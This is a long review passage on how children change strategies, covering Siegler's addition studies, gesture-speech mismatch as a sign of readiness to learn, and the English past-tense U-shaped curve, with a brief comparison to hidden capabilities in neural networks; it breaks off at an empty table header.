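Some children in the 1989 study used the min strategy but denied it. In *Conscious and unconscious strategy discoveries*, Siegler and Stern (1998) tested whether a child can discover a strategy before she knows that she has, using problems such as 18 + 5 − 5. A child can add 5 and then subtract it, or she can notice that the fives cancel and say "18" straight away.

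Siegler and Stern tested 39 German second-graders and kept the 31 who did not use this shortcut in the first session. The children had eight weekly sessions. In four of them, one group got only problems in which the numbers cancelled, and another got an equal mix of these and ordinary problems such as 18 + 5 − 7.

After each problem the child explained what she had done. If she answered within four seconds, showed no sign of calculating and said she hadn't, Siegler and Stern recorded the shortcut. If she answered just as fast but said she had added and subtracted, they recorded an "unconscious shortcut", because a second-grader could hardly do both calculations in that time. They recorded full calculation only when she took at least eight seconds.

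Almost 90 per cent of the children used the shortcut unconsciously before they reported using it. In the group that got only cancelling problems, children used it unconsciously on 80 per cent of the three trials just before their first report, compared with 9 per cent of trials in the whole experiment. This group also discovered the shortcut sooner than the other group and used it more, including on new problems where it gives the wrong answer.

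Solution times fell abruptly, from an average of 12 seconds on the three problems before a child's first unconscious shortcut to less than 3 seconds on that one. Once they could report the shortcut, children in the first group used it for the rest of the session. But a week later, fewer than 35 per cent used it on each of the first four problems. By the end of that session, more than 90 per cent were using it again. If Siegler and Stern had watched only the discovery session, they might have concluded that the children had moved suddenly and permanently to a new way of thinking.

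It is harder to establish whether the early shortcuts were unconscious. A child who has been told for two years to work things out properly may feel that just saying "18" is cheating, and claim that she added the numbers. Over the next few problems, she may decide that it's allowed. This would also make false reports most common just before the first honest one. Her fast answers still show that she had found the shortcut, so the evidence for early discovery is stronger than the evidence that she was unaware of it.

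### A statistical version of the waves

Boom replaced Siegler's hypothetical curves with a statistical model that researchers can fit to individual children's data. It puts the strategies in order, from crudest to most advanced, and gives each child a position on a single scale. Thresholds divide the scale between one strategy and the next. In simplified form, the probability that a child uses strategy *j* is

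P(*j*) = Φ(upper threshold − position) − Φ(lower threshold − position)

Here Φ is the proportion of a normal distribution below a given value. The crudest strategy has no lower threshold, so its second term is 0, and the most advanced has no upper threshold, so its first term is 1.

Suppose there are three strategies, with thresholds at −1 and 1. A child at −1 uses them about 50, 48 and 2 per cent of the time. At 0 the figures are 16, 68 and 16, and at 1 they are 2, 48 and 50. As she moves steadily along the scale, her percentages form waves like those in Siegler's graph. Boom combined this with a growth model in which every child has her own starting point and speed. The combined model separates change within a child from differences between children, which group averages can confuse.

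The thresholds have to stay in the same places over time, because otherwise a shift in the curves might reflect a change in the scale and not in the child. No fixed thresholds would work for the invented example above. With the strategies ordered as counting from one, min and retrieval, their shares go from 60, 10 and 30 per cent to 30, 30 and 40, so the two thresholds would have to be 0.27 apart before practice and 0.78 apart afterwards. ASCM allows each strategy to gain strength separately, while Boom's model requires all the shares to follow from one number. A researcher could let the scale stretch between sessions, but Boom doubts this is wise because the results would be harder to interpret.

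Boom illustrated the model with data from 75 Dutch children who answered questions each week about how marbles would roll in a tilting box. The model fit the data acceptably, but one of his four levels of understanding hardly ever occurred, and he drew no conclusions about how children come to understand chance.

Even a better fit wouldn't have shown whether development proceeds in stages or waves. Boom points out that his assumptions are compatible with many stage theories, and that a well-known study of stages of moral reasoning also found rising and falling curves across its participants. A stage theorist might interpret a child's position on the scale as the child's underlying level, and the mixture of strategies as noise around it.

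Not all children's solution times become steadily more uniform. Reeve and colleagues tested 164 Australian children on single-digit sums on four occasions over six years, and used solution times as a rough guide to strategy. In one group the times were fairly short and became less variable. In another they were long and variable at first, but improved. In a third they stayed long and variable throughout, and these children did worst at adding two-digit numbers. Their highly variable solution times seem to have been a sign of lasting difficulty, whereas Siegler's conservation study had linked varied explanations to later learning.

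### Whether testing causes the change

The children in the 1989 study solved far more sums than most four-year-olds do, received feedback, and had to explain every one. Siegler noted that children usually learn the min strategy at five or six, but that four-year-olds can learn it with a lot of practice. The study therefore probably made some of the discoveries happen earlier.

Dean and Kuhn (2005) describe research in which preadolescents also learned to design better experiments without direct instruction, as long as they kept meeting problems that required it. Dense observation is thus a kind of training, so children in a microgenetic study may change at a different speed than they would in ordinary life. Researchers could measure the difference by adding a group of similar children who are tested only at the beginning and end.

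This objection is weaker against the claim that children mix strategies. Siegler had already found this mixing in his 1987 study of kindergartners, first-graders and second-graders, which did not follow children's discovery of a strategy over weeks of practice.

### Whether the strategies are real

Siegler's evidence also depends on what children say, and the 1987 study checked their reports against solution times. The size of the smaller number accounted for 86 per cent of the variance in solution times on trials where children said they had used the min strategy, but never as much as 40 per cent on trials where they reported another strategy. Sorting the trials by unreliable reports shouldn't have produced such a difference. However, a report can be wrong about a particular trial, especially around the time of a discovery, as shown by the second-graders who answered in under three seconds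 and said they had calculated. Reports are most convincing when researchers can compare them with a videotape or a solution time.

The timing of researchers' questions can also affect how much variability they find. Hrysanidis, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Working memory strategies in children aged 7–10 years*, interviewed 63 children about how they had remembered letters, digits, instructions and pictures in five memory tasks. The interviewers asked about each task only once, after the children had finished all five, and the children tended to report only one strategy per task. This is weaker evidence against widespread variability than it would be if the interviewers had asked after each problem, as Siegler did, because a child who switched methods halfway through a task might mention only the one she used most or the one she remembered. Children may also vary their strategies less on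 memory tasks than on sums.

A more basic worry is that researchers decide what counts as a strategy. Hrysanidis and colleagues started with a list from earlier research, added labels for reports that didn't fit, removed labels nobody used, and ended up with 20 categories. That is reasonable, but a different team might have ended up with 12 and found less variability.

Siegler came across this problem in his own work. He and Stern had identified five strategies for problems like 18 + 5 − 5. When he and Roberto Araya built a simulation, SCADS*, they needed only two, calculation and the shortcut. The other three patterns appeared when the shortcut interrupted a calculation at different points. For example, if the program had already added 18 and 5 before the shortcut took over, it appeared to be using a separate strategy. As the shortcut began to interrupt earlier, the program moved through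 the same patterns as the children. The apparent series of overlapping strategies could have been one process gradually starting sooner.

Hansen and colleagues raise a similar possibility for addition. Their program often retrieved the larger number without counting it out, then followed the rest of the sum strategy. Nobody seems to have reported this in children, but Siegler and Jenkins would have classified it as the ordinary sum strategy under their definition. Children may assemble a solution from smaller parts as they go along. If so, the waves would still describe how often the familiar combinations occur, but the parts would explain the change better.

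The categories are still not arbitrary. A child who says "5, 6, 7, 8" is audibly doing something different from a child who counts three fingers, five fingers and then all eight. The boundaries are less certain for strategies that leave no visible trace.

### New strategies and new concepts

Children may adopt a new strategy slowly, but its first use is a discrete event. The overlapping-waves model allows for this, since it claims that children discover new strategies. Jones and VanLehn break the change from the sum strategy to the min strategy into three separate changes: the child stops counting out one of the numbers, learns to start with the larger, and counts the total while she is still counting out the other number. The shortcut sum already contains the last of these. So a child's first use of the min strategy may be sudden, even though she acquires the knowledge behind it in pieces.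 This counts against describing each discovery as a very small stage, as a stage theorist could.

It is less clear whether the model can explain how children acquire a new concept. A child who learns the min strategy already knows what adding is for. Understanding that the total must include both numbers is a bigger conceptual advance than finding a way to count less, but Shrager and Siegler built that understanding into SCADS from the start, in its goal sketch. The five-year-olds who could judge unfamiliar strategies show that children have something like a goal sketch, but their judgments don't explain how children acquire it.

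Researchers can describe conceptual change in terms of waves, as Siegler's conservation study did with children's explanations and Boom did with levels of understanding of chance. In *Strategies of Knowledge Acquisition*, Deanna Kuhn and her colleagues had preadolescents and adults work on physical and social problems twice a week for ten weeks, and both groups came to use better reasoning strategies. According to a summary on Education for Thinking's *Microgenetic Method* page, such research has repeatedly found variability within individuals. But a curve showing that one explanation becomes more common doesn't show how a child came to understand that explanation. Piaget at least tried to answer that question, even if his answer was wrong.

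### The stage criteria in simple addition

The evidence from simple addition counts most strongly against the stage model's prediction that mixed states are rare. Individual children use several strategies for long periods, and a new strategy usually joins the old ones before it replaces any of them. Children's strategy use also shows weak coherence, since they at first apply a new strategy to only some of the sums it would suit.

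The shortcut sum strategy fairly regularly appears before the min strategy, though the preschool's teaching may partly explain this order. The min strategy is a different procedure from the sum strategy, but probably not a different kind of thinking. Whether the change looks abrupt depends on what you measure, because a child's first use of a strategy can be sudden but its spread is usually slow. Researchers can vary practice and challenge problems independently of the child's strategy, but these causes are better at explaining how often the child uses a strategy than how the child thought of it.

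## Gestures that disagree with speech as a sign of readiness to learn

Siegler and Jenkins recorded one strategy for each sum, so their data could show a child mixing strategies only from one sum to the next. But a child can also express two ideas about one problem at once. Susan Goldin-Meadow, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, and her colleagues found that children who often explain a problem one way in speech and another way in gesture tend to learn more from a lesson on it. They call this disagreement a gesture–speech mismatch and think it marks a transition between two stable ways of understanding the problem.

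### How researchers code a mismatch

The answer to 3 + 4 + 5 = __ + 5 is 7, because both sides must equal 12. A child who writes 17 might say "I added 3 plus 4 plus 5 plus 5" while pointing to the 3, the 4 and the blank. Her spoken strategy is wrong, but her gestures show a correct one, which is to add the 3 and the 4 and put the sum in the blank. This works because there is a 5 on each side.

Alibali, McNeil and Perrott (1998), in *What Makes Children Change Their Minds?*, give examples of how children express four strategies for this problem:

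| Strategy | In speech | In gesture | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add all | Mentions adding 3, 4, 5 and 5 | Points to all four numbers, then the blank | 17 |
| Add to the equal sign | Mentions adding 3, 4 and 5 | Points to the three numbers on the left, then the blank | 12 |
| Grouping | Mentions adding 3 and 4 | Points to 3 and 4, then the blank | 7 |
| Equalize | Says that both sides make 12 | Points along the left side, drops the hand, then points to the right-hand 5 and the blank | 7 |

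Coders classify the speech with the picture turned off and the gestures with the sound turned off, so that neither influences how they interpret the other. They interpret the gestures with a dictionary they make beforehand by noting which gestures usually go with which spoken strategies. Garber, Alibali and Goldin-Meadow (1998) report that independent observers tend to give the same gesture the same meaning. If a child expresses one strategy in speech and a different one in gesture, the explanation is a mismatch. In the equivalence studies, each child usually explains six problems, and researchers call her discordant if at least three explanations are mismatches, and concordant otherwise.

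Coders may agree on how to label a gesture even if it doesn't reflect a strategy. If a child says she added the numbers up to the equal sign but also points to the 5 on the right, they record "add all" in gesture, though she may only have noticed the 5. Alibali and colleagues themselves suggest that mismatching gestures reflect information a child has taken in but not used. Siegler saw a similar sign in his 1976 balance scale study. Many 5- and 8-year-olds judged only by weight, but the 8-year-olds' head movements suggested they had noticed distance too, and they were more likely to learn a better rule when he taught them.

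### Predicting who will learn

Defining readiness by later learning would be circular, so researchers need a sign they can see before the lesson. *Transitions in Concept Acquisition* (Goldin-Meadow, Alibali and Church, 1993) describes how Brainerd reanalysed many studies of conservation training in 1977 and found that one obvious candidate, solving some problems of a certain kind and failing others, did not predict learning. Children with mixed results finished ahead of children who had failed everything, but only because they had started ahead. They had not gained more from the training.

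Breckinridge Church and Goldin-Meadow (1986) asked children aged 5 to 8 to explain their answers to conservation tasks. One child said that the dish was lower than the glass while showing their widths with her hand, which she curved widely near the dish and more narrowly near the glass. According to Perry, Church and Goldin-Meadow (1992), in *Is Gesture-Speech Mismatch A General Index of Transitional Knowledge?*, 46 per cent of the children were discordant. After training, these children were more likely than the others to give a correct reason for conserving that they had not given before. Church found the same pattern when she counted new correct judgments instead of new reasons.

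In 1988 Perry, Church and Goldin-Meadow did a similar study with equivalence problems. None of the 37 children, aged 9 and 10, could solve any of the problems beforehand. After a lesson on the principle that the two sides must be equal, 8 of the 13 discordant children (62 per cent) passed both a test of similar problems and a test with multiplication, compared with 6 of the 24 concordant children (25 per cent). Age, school grade and mathematical ability did not account for the difference. The study was small, however, and one fewer success among the discordant children would have made the result statistically non-significant.

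In a 1993 study, Alibali and Goldin-Meadow followed another group of fourth-graders through a series of lessons. Children who learned equivalence first expressed the same wrong strategy in speech and gesture, then went through a period of mismatches, and finally expressed the same correct strategy in both. Goldin-Meadow and colleagues also listed every strategy that 58 of these children expressed before the lessons. The 35 discordant children expressed an average of 1.77 strategies only in gesture, compared with 0.52 for the 23 concordant children. Both groups rarely expressed a strategy only in speech.

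*Modelling Learning Using Evidence from Speech and Gesture* (Alibali and Goldin-Meadow, 1993) compares two models that might explain this pattern. Suppose a child has three equally likely ideas about a problem and can gesture all three, but can put only two of them into words. In the first model, she chooses what to say and what to gesture separately, so they match one time in three (2 × 1/3 × 1/2). In the second, she chooses a single idea and talks about a different one only when she has no words for the first, so they match two times in three. The first model predicted the wrong number of matches at two of three points in the study, while the second fitted at all three. Alibali and Goldin-Meadow concluded that children can at first express new ideas only in gesture, and later find words for them. The fit is less impressive than it sounds, because a strategy that a child only ever gestured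 must have come from a mismatch, so the list of her strategies already reflects much of what the model is meant to predict.

Children might also produce the second idea only when someone asks for an explanation. To test this, Goldin-Meadow and three colleagues had children remember a list of words while solving equivalence problems. Both discordant and concordant children got almost every problem wrong, but the discordant children remembered fewer words. This suggests they were working harder while solving the problems, as you would expect if they were considering two ideas at once.

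### Making children gesture

None of this shows that gesturing helps a child learn. She may gesture about grouping because she is close to understanding it, and would have learned just as much without gesturing. In a 2007 experiment, Sara Broaders, Susan Wagner Cook, Zachary Mitchell and Goldin-Meadow told some children to gesture while they explained equivalence problems and others not to. Children told to gesture often expressed correct strategies they had not expressed before, but only in gesture. They were also more likely than the other group to succeed after a later lesson. Part of the difference could be due to the effort the other children needed to keep their hands still.

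Goldin-Meadow, Cook and Mitchell taught children gestures in 2009. Some learned to hold two fingers in a V under the two numbers to be grouped, and then point to the blank. Others learned to make the V under the wrong pair of numbers, and a third group learned no gestures. All the children then had the same lesson. Those taught the correct gesture learned most, followed by those taught the partly correct one. The gestures seemed to help because children began to mention grouping in speech, an idea they had met only in their own gestures.

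These experiments are good evidence that gesturing can cause learning, but weaker evidence about the role of mismatch. A V-shaped gesture under the 3 and the 4 may help simply by making the child look at the right numbers. When children in another experiment learned a new concept about language, gestures that matched their speech and gestures that added to it both worked better than speech alone, but only for children with good phonological skills.

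Alibali and colleagues found a way to influence mismatches without telling children to gesture. They gave 51 fourth-graders who could not solve the problems four more to practise on, and told some of the children to notice where the equal sign was. These children kept producing mismatches at about the same rate, while children who had ordinary practice produced fewer. The children told to notice the equal sign were also the most likely to add new strategies in gesture. But almost all the new strategies in the study were wrong, so a child can consider more strategies without getting any closer to the right one. Four weeks later, the groups no longer differed reliably in their mismatches.

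### A transition or an ordinary mixture

Goldin-Meadow and colleagues interpret mismatch as an unstable period between two stable ones, which would fit a stage account, at least for one concept at a time. The sequence from matching to mismatching and back supports this interpretation. So does a study in which Church followed children for several months without training them, and many of the children whose gestures had disagreed with their speech went back to a single wrong idea, which suggests that the mixed state is unstable. But Goldin-Meadow and colleagues distinguish this transition from Piaget's transition between whole stages of thought. A child's gestures and speech can disagree about equivalence while they agree about conservation.

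On the other reading, a mismatch is the mixture of strategies that the overlapping-waves model describes, seen within one problem instead of across several. The lists of strategies favour this reading. Concordant children averaged 2.09 strategies over the six problems, but they should have used only one if they were in a stable state with one idea. Discordant children averaged 3.37.

The line between the groups is also somewhat arbitrary, because a child with three mismatches counts as discordant and a child with two doesn't. When Perry and colleagues compared proportions of mismatches instead of sorting children into groups, mismatches made up 42 per cent of the explanations of children who later learned and 25 per cent for those who didn't. That difference is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction.

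The return to matching fits both stages and overlapping waves. Siegler's model also allows one strategy to eventually become dominant, and a child who understands the equal sign has little reason to keep adding all the numbers. The evidence seems to fit a temporary increase in the number of strategies better than a move between two states with one strategy each.

### When mismatch fails to predict learning

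In 1991 Addison Stone and two colleagues asked 15-year-olds to work out what makes a rod bend. Mismatches between gesture and speech were common, but they did not predict who would improve.

In reply, Perry and colleagues pointed out that Stone's team had left out explanations without meaningful gestures. They argued that a child who only speaks has expressed one idea, so her explanation should count against a mismatch. This is reasonable, but their original result depends on including those explanations. When they excluded them from their own 1988 data, 53 per cent of discordant children and 38 per cent of concordant children succeeded, and the difference was no longer significant. The original measure may therefore have picked up how much children gestured as well as how often their gestures disagreed with their speech. This matters because telling children to gesture can help them learn.

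Perry and colleagues also objected that the lesson about rods may have been too shallow, because they think mismatch predicts only deeper learning. When Perry had taught children a procedure for solving equivalence problems without the principle behind it, discordant children did no better than concordant ones. They may be right, but researchers would have to decide which lessons count as deep before seeing the results, or they could explain away any failed prediction by calling the lesson shallow.

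The prediction has also held for children learning what number words mean (Gibson, Gunderson and colleagues, 2019, *Number Gestures Predict Learning of Number Words*). But Goldin-Meadow and colleagues don't expect it to hold everywhere. A child who extends a correct method, or just gets faster at it, may have no rival idea to express in gesture.

### Hidden capabilities in neural networks

A neural network can also have an ability that its ordinary output doesn't reveal. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained a diffusion model, a network that produces pictures by gradually removing random noise, on simple coloured shapes. The training pictures showed large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, but no small blue ones. The researchers then tried to get a small blue circle from each checkpoint in three ways:

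- **Ordinary prompting:** they gave the model the usual numbers for size and colour.
- **Overprompting:** they exaggerated the colour. For example, red, green and blue values of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 became 0.3, 0.3 and 0.7.
- **Latent intervention:** they changed the network's internal numbers directly, by adding or subtracting the component for a concept such as blue.

Overprompting and latent intervention worked from about 6,000 training steps in all five runs. Ordinary prompting worked only from about 8,000 steps, and in some runs it never worked. Park's team also put the part of the finished network that processes the prompt into earlier checkpoints. In the runs where ordinary prompting worked in the finished network, this let checkpoints from about 6,000 steps onward draw the circle. The later training seems mainly to have connected the prompt to an ability that was already there.

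In a test with photographs of faces, ordinary prompts still failed to produce a woman in a hat after 2 million training steps, although latent interventions could produce one after about 500,000.

Park and colleagues suggest that the hidden ability appears suddenly, and the close agreement between runs and methods supports this. But they measured accuracy with a classifier that sorts each picture into a category, so a circle that slowly turns from purple to blue could register as a sudden change. *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization* (2024) takes a more mathematical approach, using a simplified task to explain why diffusion models learn concepts in a particular order.

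Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, found a related gap in small transformers trained on eight tasks, including sorting and multiplication. Probes could recover correct answers from the networks' internal states before the networks could produce those answers. On easy tasks, the networks learned too fast for Billa to detect internal changes before performance improved. A probe can't show that a network uses this information, so this is weaker evidence than Park's, where the network itself drew the circle.

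*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the nearest parallel to the 1988 lesson. It compares two checkpoints of OLMo, an openly released language model, that each solved 3.5 per cent of a set of arithmetic problems. Both then had the same further training, in which a program rewarded correct answers. In their best runs, one checkpoint reached 8.5 per cent and the other 55 per cent. Like the children who all failed the first test, the checkpoints started with the same score but differed greatly in how much they could improve with training.

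Mao and colleagues divide OLMo's development into three periods. At first, even rewarding correct answers achieves little. Later those rewards work, and later still the model sometimes improves a lot when the rewards are random. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the improvement must come from what the model already knows and from the prompt. With random rewards, one checkpoint rose from 13.5 to 57 per cent in its best run, but the average gain over 16 runs was only 13.7 percentage points. The last period also begins when OLMo's developers switched to more selective and task-focused training text. Van der Maas and Molenaar would not count a change as a transition if it had such an abrupt external cause.

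The network's likeness to children is limited. A child gestures unprompted and can reveal an idea the experimenter didn't expect, whereas Park's team had to know they wanted blue before they could add it. A child's mismatch may also contain no hidden knowledge of the answer, since she can say "add to the equal sign" and gesture "add all", which are both wrong. And nothing in Park's results suggests that the network was weighing two rival solutions, as the word-memory experiment suggests discordant children do.

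The network studies have also not linked hidden abilities to later learning, as the children's studies did. Park's team found a hidden ability but did not test whether it made a checkpoint learn more from extra training. Mao's team measured the response to training by carrying out the training. Defining readiness by that response is circular, which is the problem the gesture researchers were trying to avoid.

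### Mismatch and the stage criteria

Mismatch provides some evidence that children progress in a fixed order, from errors in which speech and gesture match, to mismatches, to correct answers in which they match again, though children can also go back. Understanding that the two sides of an equation must be equal is plausibly different in kind from adding every number, especially when a child can apply that understanding to multiplication. But mixed states are not rare, since 35 per cent of the children in the 1988 study and 60 per cent of those in the 1993 analysis were discordant before any lesson. These studies don't establish how long children stay that way.

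The same child's gestures can disagree with speech about one concept and match it about another, so there is no coherence across tasks. The evidence for an abrupt change is also weak, and Alibali and colleagues describe children's strategy change as typically gradual. Mismatch does give researchers a sign of readiness separate from the test score, as Brainerd had asked for. The experiments with taught gestures suggest that gesturing can be an independent cause, but mismatch itself is not one.

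## The English past tense and the return of errors

In most of the cases so far, children improve with age or practice, but some get worse at the English past tense before they get better. A two-year-old may say "went" for months, then begin to say "goed" now and then, and take years to stop. A graph of the share of her irregular past tenses that are correct dips and then recovers as she gets older, so psychologists call this development U-shaped.

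"Goed" is an overregularization, a regular ending on an irregular word. Marcus (1996) notes in *Why do children say "breaked"?* that about 180 English verbs have irregular past tenses and that parents almost never regularize them, so children can't simply be copying the mistake. They must have picked up a general pattern, which they also apply to invented words. In Jean Berko's 1958 experiment, children told about a man who likes to "rick" readily said that yesterday he "ricked". The usual explanation was that a child first memorizes past tenses one at a time, then discovers a rule and applies it too widely. Memorizing forms and applying a rule would differ in kind, and the dip in accuracy would mark the boundary between two stages.

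### How often children say "goed"

Gary Marcus, Steven Pinker and four colleagues analysed 11,521 irregular past tenses from the everyday speech of 83 children for *Overregularization in language acquisition* (1992). They reported a median error rate of 2.5 per cent, which stayed roughly constant from the age of two into the school years. They found no period in which "goed" replaced "went", though many textbooks describe one.

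A low average could still hide a short, severe relapse. A child who got 96 per cent of her irregular verbs wrong in one month and made no errors in 28 others would average only 3.3 per cent. Marcus, Ullman and colleagues therefore looked at individual children month by month in *Overregularization* (1990), an earlier report on the same research. In their worst months, Adam regularized 6 per cent of his irregular past tenses, Sarah 12 per cent and Eve 21 per cent. Abe, the son of the psychologist Stan Kuczaj, made far more errors than most children, but even in his worst month he reached only about 50 per cent.

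Correct and incorrect forms coexist in the same child, sometimes in the same conversation. Abe once said "comed" in one sentence and "came" in the next. Adam regularized "feel" just before he turned three and was still doing it at five. Errors fade very slowly. The error rate was 2.8 per cent in a large sample of first-graders and about 0.8 per cent in a sample of fourth-graders.

With errors this rare, a child's early recordings might contain none just by luck. Marcus and colleagues tested this by assuming that a child's chance of an error, *p*, never changed. The probability that her first *n* irregular past tenses would all be correct is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Eve's overall error rate was 7.3 per cent, and she produced eight correct forms before her first error. The probability of such a run is 0.927⁸, or about 0.54, so her early success could easily be luck. But Adam produced 424 correct forms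 before his first error and Sarah 253. For each of them the probability was below one in a thousand, so these two children did get worse. For the other three children with early enough recordings, including Eve, the test was inconclusive.

Even Adam's decline was small, from 100 per cent correct to about 98. It was a real decline, though, because he had previously used the correct form of 15 of the 23 verbs he later regularized.

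In *More overregularizations after all* (2000), the developmental psychologist Michael Maratsos disputed the claim that errors are rare. He argued that Abe, Adam and Sarah all had periods of substantial overregularization, and that overall rates would be low even if children treated "comed" as a genuine alternative to "came". Abe, for example, regularized "come" 54 times out of 73, or 74 per cent, but "say" only 3 times out of 280, so his combined error rate for the two verbs was only 16 per cent. The low overall rate is therefore good evidence against a general relapse, but it doesn't rule out a long relapse on particular verbs.

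Experiments find much more overregularization than recordings of everyday speech. In a 1978 study by Kuczaj, the rate was 29 per cent at ages three to four, 49 per cent at five to six, and 1 per cent at seven to eight. But in such experiments an adult says something like "This girl knows how to swim" and asks what she did yesterday. Hearing "swim" may make it easier to add "-ed" than to recall "swam". The depth of the U therefore depends heavily on how researchers collect the verbs.

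### A network with no rule for "-ed"

In 1986, three years before McClelland's balance scale network, Rumelhart and McClelland set out to show in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* that a system could behave as if it followed a rule without containing one. They compared this to a honeycomb, whose pattern can be described by a rule but comes from balls of wax pressing against each other.

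Rumelhart and McClelland's network turned the sound of a verb into the sound of its past tense. It had a fixed number of input units, so they needed a way to represent words of any length. They first divided each word into overlapping groups of three sounds. "Came", for instance, becomes start–k–ay, k–ay–m and ay–m–end. With 35 speech sounds there are 42,875 possible groups, too many for the computers of the time, so they replaced each group with a set of broader features. One unit, for example, came on for any vowel between two consonants that block the flow of air through the mouth, as *k* and *m* do. This left 460 input units and 460 output units, with every input connected to every output and no hidden units between them.

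After each verb, the training program compared every output unit with the correct answer and changed connections only for the units that were wrong. If a unit was off and should have been on, the program strengthened its connections from the active input units. If it was on and should have been off, the program weakened those connections.

Rumelhart and McClelland trained the network in two phases:

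| | Verbs | Regular verbs | Passes through the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phase | 10 | 2 (20%) | 10 |
| Second phase | 420 | 336 (80%) | 190 |

The first phase used ten very common verbs, such as "come", "go" and "look", and the network learned them fairly well. Rumelhart and McClelland then added the other 410 verbs, and performance on the irregular verbs fell at once. To identify the errors, they compared how strongly the network's output supported a few candidates, such as "gave", "give", "gived" and "gaved". From about the 11th pass to the 30th, the regularized forms together had stronger support than the correct ones. After that, the correct forms slowly recovered.

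A much smaller network shows why this happens. It has eight input and eight output units, and each input pattern switches on three units: one of 1 to 3, one of 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The rule is to keep the first two and swap 7 and 8, so 2-4-7 becomes 2-4-8. The one exception, 1-4-7, stays the same. Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on the exception and one regular pattern, and it got nearly 90 per cent of the output units right for both. Then they added the other 16 regular patterns. The exception shares connections with regular patterns such as 1-5-7 and 2-4-7, and training on those patterns pushed the shared connections towards swapping 7 and 8. After 40 rounds the network still got the last two units wrong for the exception more than half the time. The exception had much influence on the connections only when the network made few mistakes on regular patterns. After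 500 rounds the network nearly always got the exception right.

The full network was less successful with new verbs. *Learning the Past Tense of English Verbs*, a later comparison of networks with a program that learns symbolic rules, reports that the network gave wrong or ambiguous answers for 37 of 86 verbs it hadn't been trained on. It failed on 93 per cent of the irregular verbs, which is understandable, since nobody could guess "went" from "go". But those make up only 13 of the 37 failures, so it must also have had trouble with about a third of the regular verbs, where a child could just add "-ed".

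### The change in the training set

Pinker and Prince replied in 1988 with a long critique, *On Language and Connectionism*. Their most important objection was that the network's performance fell exactly when the training set changed. Regular verbs went from 20 to 80 per cent of the list between one pass and the next, so the dip came from the list and not from any reorganisation within the network. It was therefore not a transition by van der Maas and Molenaar's standard, which requires the causes to change continuously. Pinker and Prince added that a suitable training schedule could probably produce a curve of almost any shape.

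Rumelhart and McClelland had admitted that their schedule exaggerated the change. They defended it by arguing that children learn common verbs first, that these tend to be irregular, and that a child's vocabulary then grows very quickly. A child who can learn past tenses only for verbs she already knows would suddenly meet many regular ones, even if her parents' speech had not changed.

This account predicts that the regular share of children's verbs should rise before the errors begin. Pinker and Prince tested this by counting the verbs that Adam, Eve and Sarah used in samples from five points in their development, along with those of a fourth child at the one-word stage. The regular share stayed close to 50 per cent, with no consistent rise before the errors began. In the speech that Eve heard, irregular verbs were about three times as common as regular ones. The network's training reversed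 this balance because it presented each of the ten common verbs only ten times before adding a large set of mostly regular verbs.

The linguist Geoffrey Sampson objected that small samples miss rare verbs, which are mostly regular, and so could hide the growth. Marcus and colleagues later estimated the children's vocabularies more carefully, partly with the capture–recapture method that biologists use to count animals they haven't seen. *Overregularization in language acquisition* reports that errors did not increase with the number or share of regular verbs in parents' speech, children's speech or children's vocabularies.

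Plurals may be an even harder case for the explanation. Only 4 of the 25 most common countable English nouns in one standard list are irregular, so a child never has a vocabulary of mostly irregular plurals. Yet Adam said "feet" nine times in his recordings, starting at age two, before he first said "foots" at nearly four.

### Errors without a sudden change in training

Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman accepted that the sudden addition of verbs was unrealistic, and asked whether a network would make such errors without it. In simulations published in 1991, they used a network with a layer of hidden units and a vocabulary of invented verbs. Some of these verbs took a suffix, some changed a vowel, some stayed the same and some changed completely, like "go" and "went". Plunkett and Marchman varied how many verbs were of each type and how often each verb appeared. In later simulations, they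 started with a small vocabulary and gradually enlarged it. The network moved from learning verbs one at a time to treating them systematically, and the change depended on how many regular verbs it had been trained on.

They also questioned whether children follow a single U-shaped curve. *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (Kirov and Cotterell, 2018) describes their distinction between a macro U, in which all irregular verbs get worse together, and micro Us, in which each verb switches between correct and regularized forms at its own rate. Abe's verbs look much more like micro Us. By the age of five he had apparently mastered "eat", while his accuracy on "win" rose and fell with no clear trend.

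Marcus and colleagues were not persuaded. They pointed out that counting any verb that is right once and then wrong once as a U would also turn up Us in a series of coin tosses. In the 1991 simulations, performance began far below 100 per cent and mostly rose, with small dips. In an early version of the growing-vocabulary simulations, the errors affected only newer verbs and never the first ones the network learned, whereas Adam began to get familiar verbs wrong. Plunkett and Marchman had answered the objection about sudden training, but their networks' errors still differed from children's.

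In *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning*, Sabatelli (2026) used a fixed training set to teach a small network to reproduce a smooth curve that is shifted upwards by 0.8 along one short stretch. The curve represents the regular pattern, and the shifted stretch contains the exceptions, which made up about 15 per cent of the examples. Within that stretch, an output with a shift of 0 would follow the regular pattern, and a shift of 0.8 would be correct. The average shift over 20 runs rose to about 0.65, fell to 0.43, and then climbed towards 0.8. During the fall, the network was still improving on the regular part of the curve.

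The dip was deepest, at about 0.5, when exceptions made up 2.5 per cent of the examples, and it almost vanished at 40 per cent. Sabatelli tried three other curves, and one of them produced practically no dip. So a network can partly lose an exception it has begun to learn even though its training stays the same, but this depends on the problem.

It is hard to say which of these conditions resembles a child's. About half of a young child's verbs are irregular, which would suggest hardly any dip. But Sabatelli's exceptions all differ from the curve by the same amount, so learning one helps with the rest, whereas knowing "went" doesn't help a child learn "thought".

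### A blocked rule or one graded system

The two sides in this dispute agree that children memorise irregular verbs. They disagree about where the regular ones come from.

Marcus and colleagues argue that a speaker has a memory for irregular forms and a rule that can add "-ed" to any verb. If she retrieves "went" from memory, it blocks the rule. If she can't retrieve it in time, the rule supplies "goed". Adults make the same kind of error with irregular verbs they rarely hear. Asked for the past tense of the old verb "shend" ("to shame"), most people would say "shended" instead of the correct "shent". A child has heard "went" far less often than an adult has, so she sometimes can't retrieve it.

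In Rumelhart and McClelland's view, a single set of connections produces both "went" and "walked", and the rule only describes what those connections usually do. "Goed" appears when the support from all the verbs that take "-ed" outweighs what the child has learned about "go". Their explanation of the dip required a shift towards regular verbs, but later versions of the theory allow the number of verbs of each type and the frequency of each verb to interact.

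| | Rule plus memory | One graded system | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
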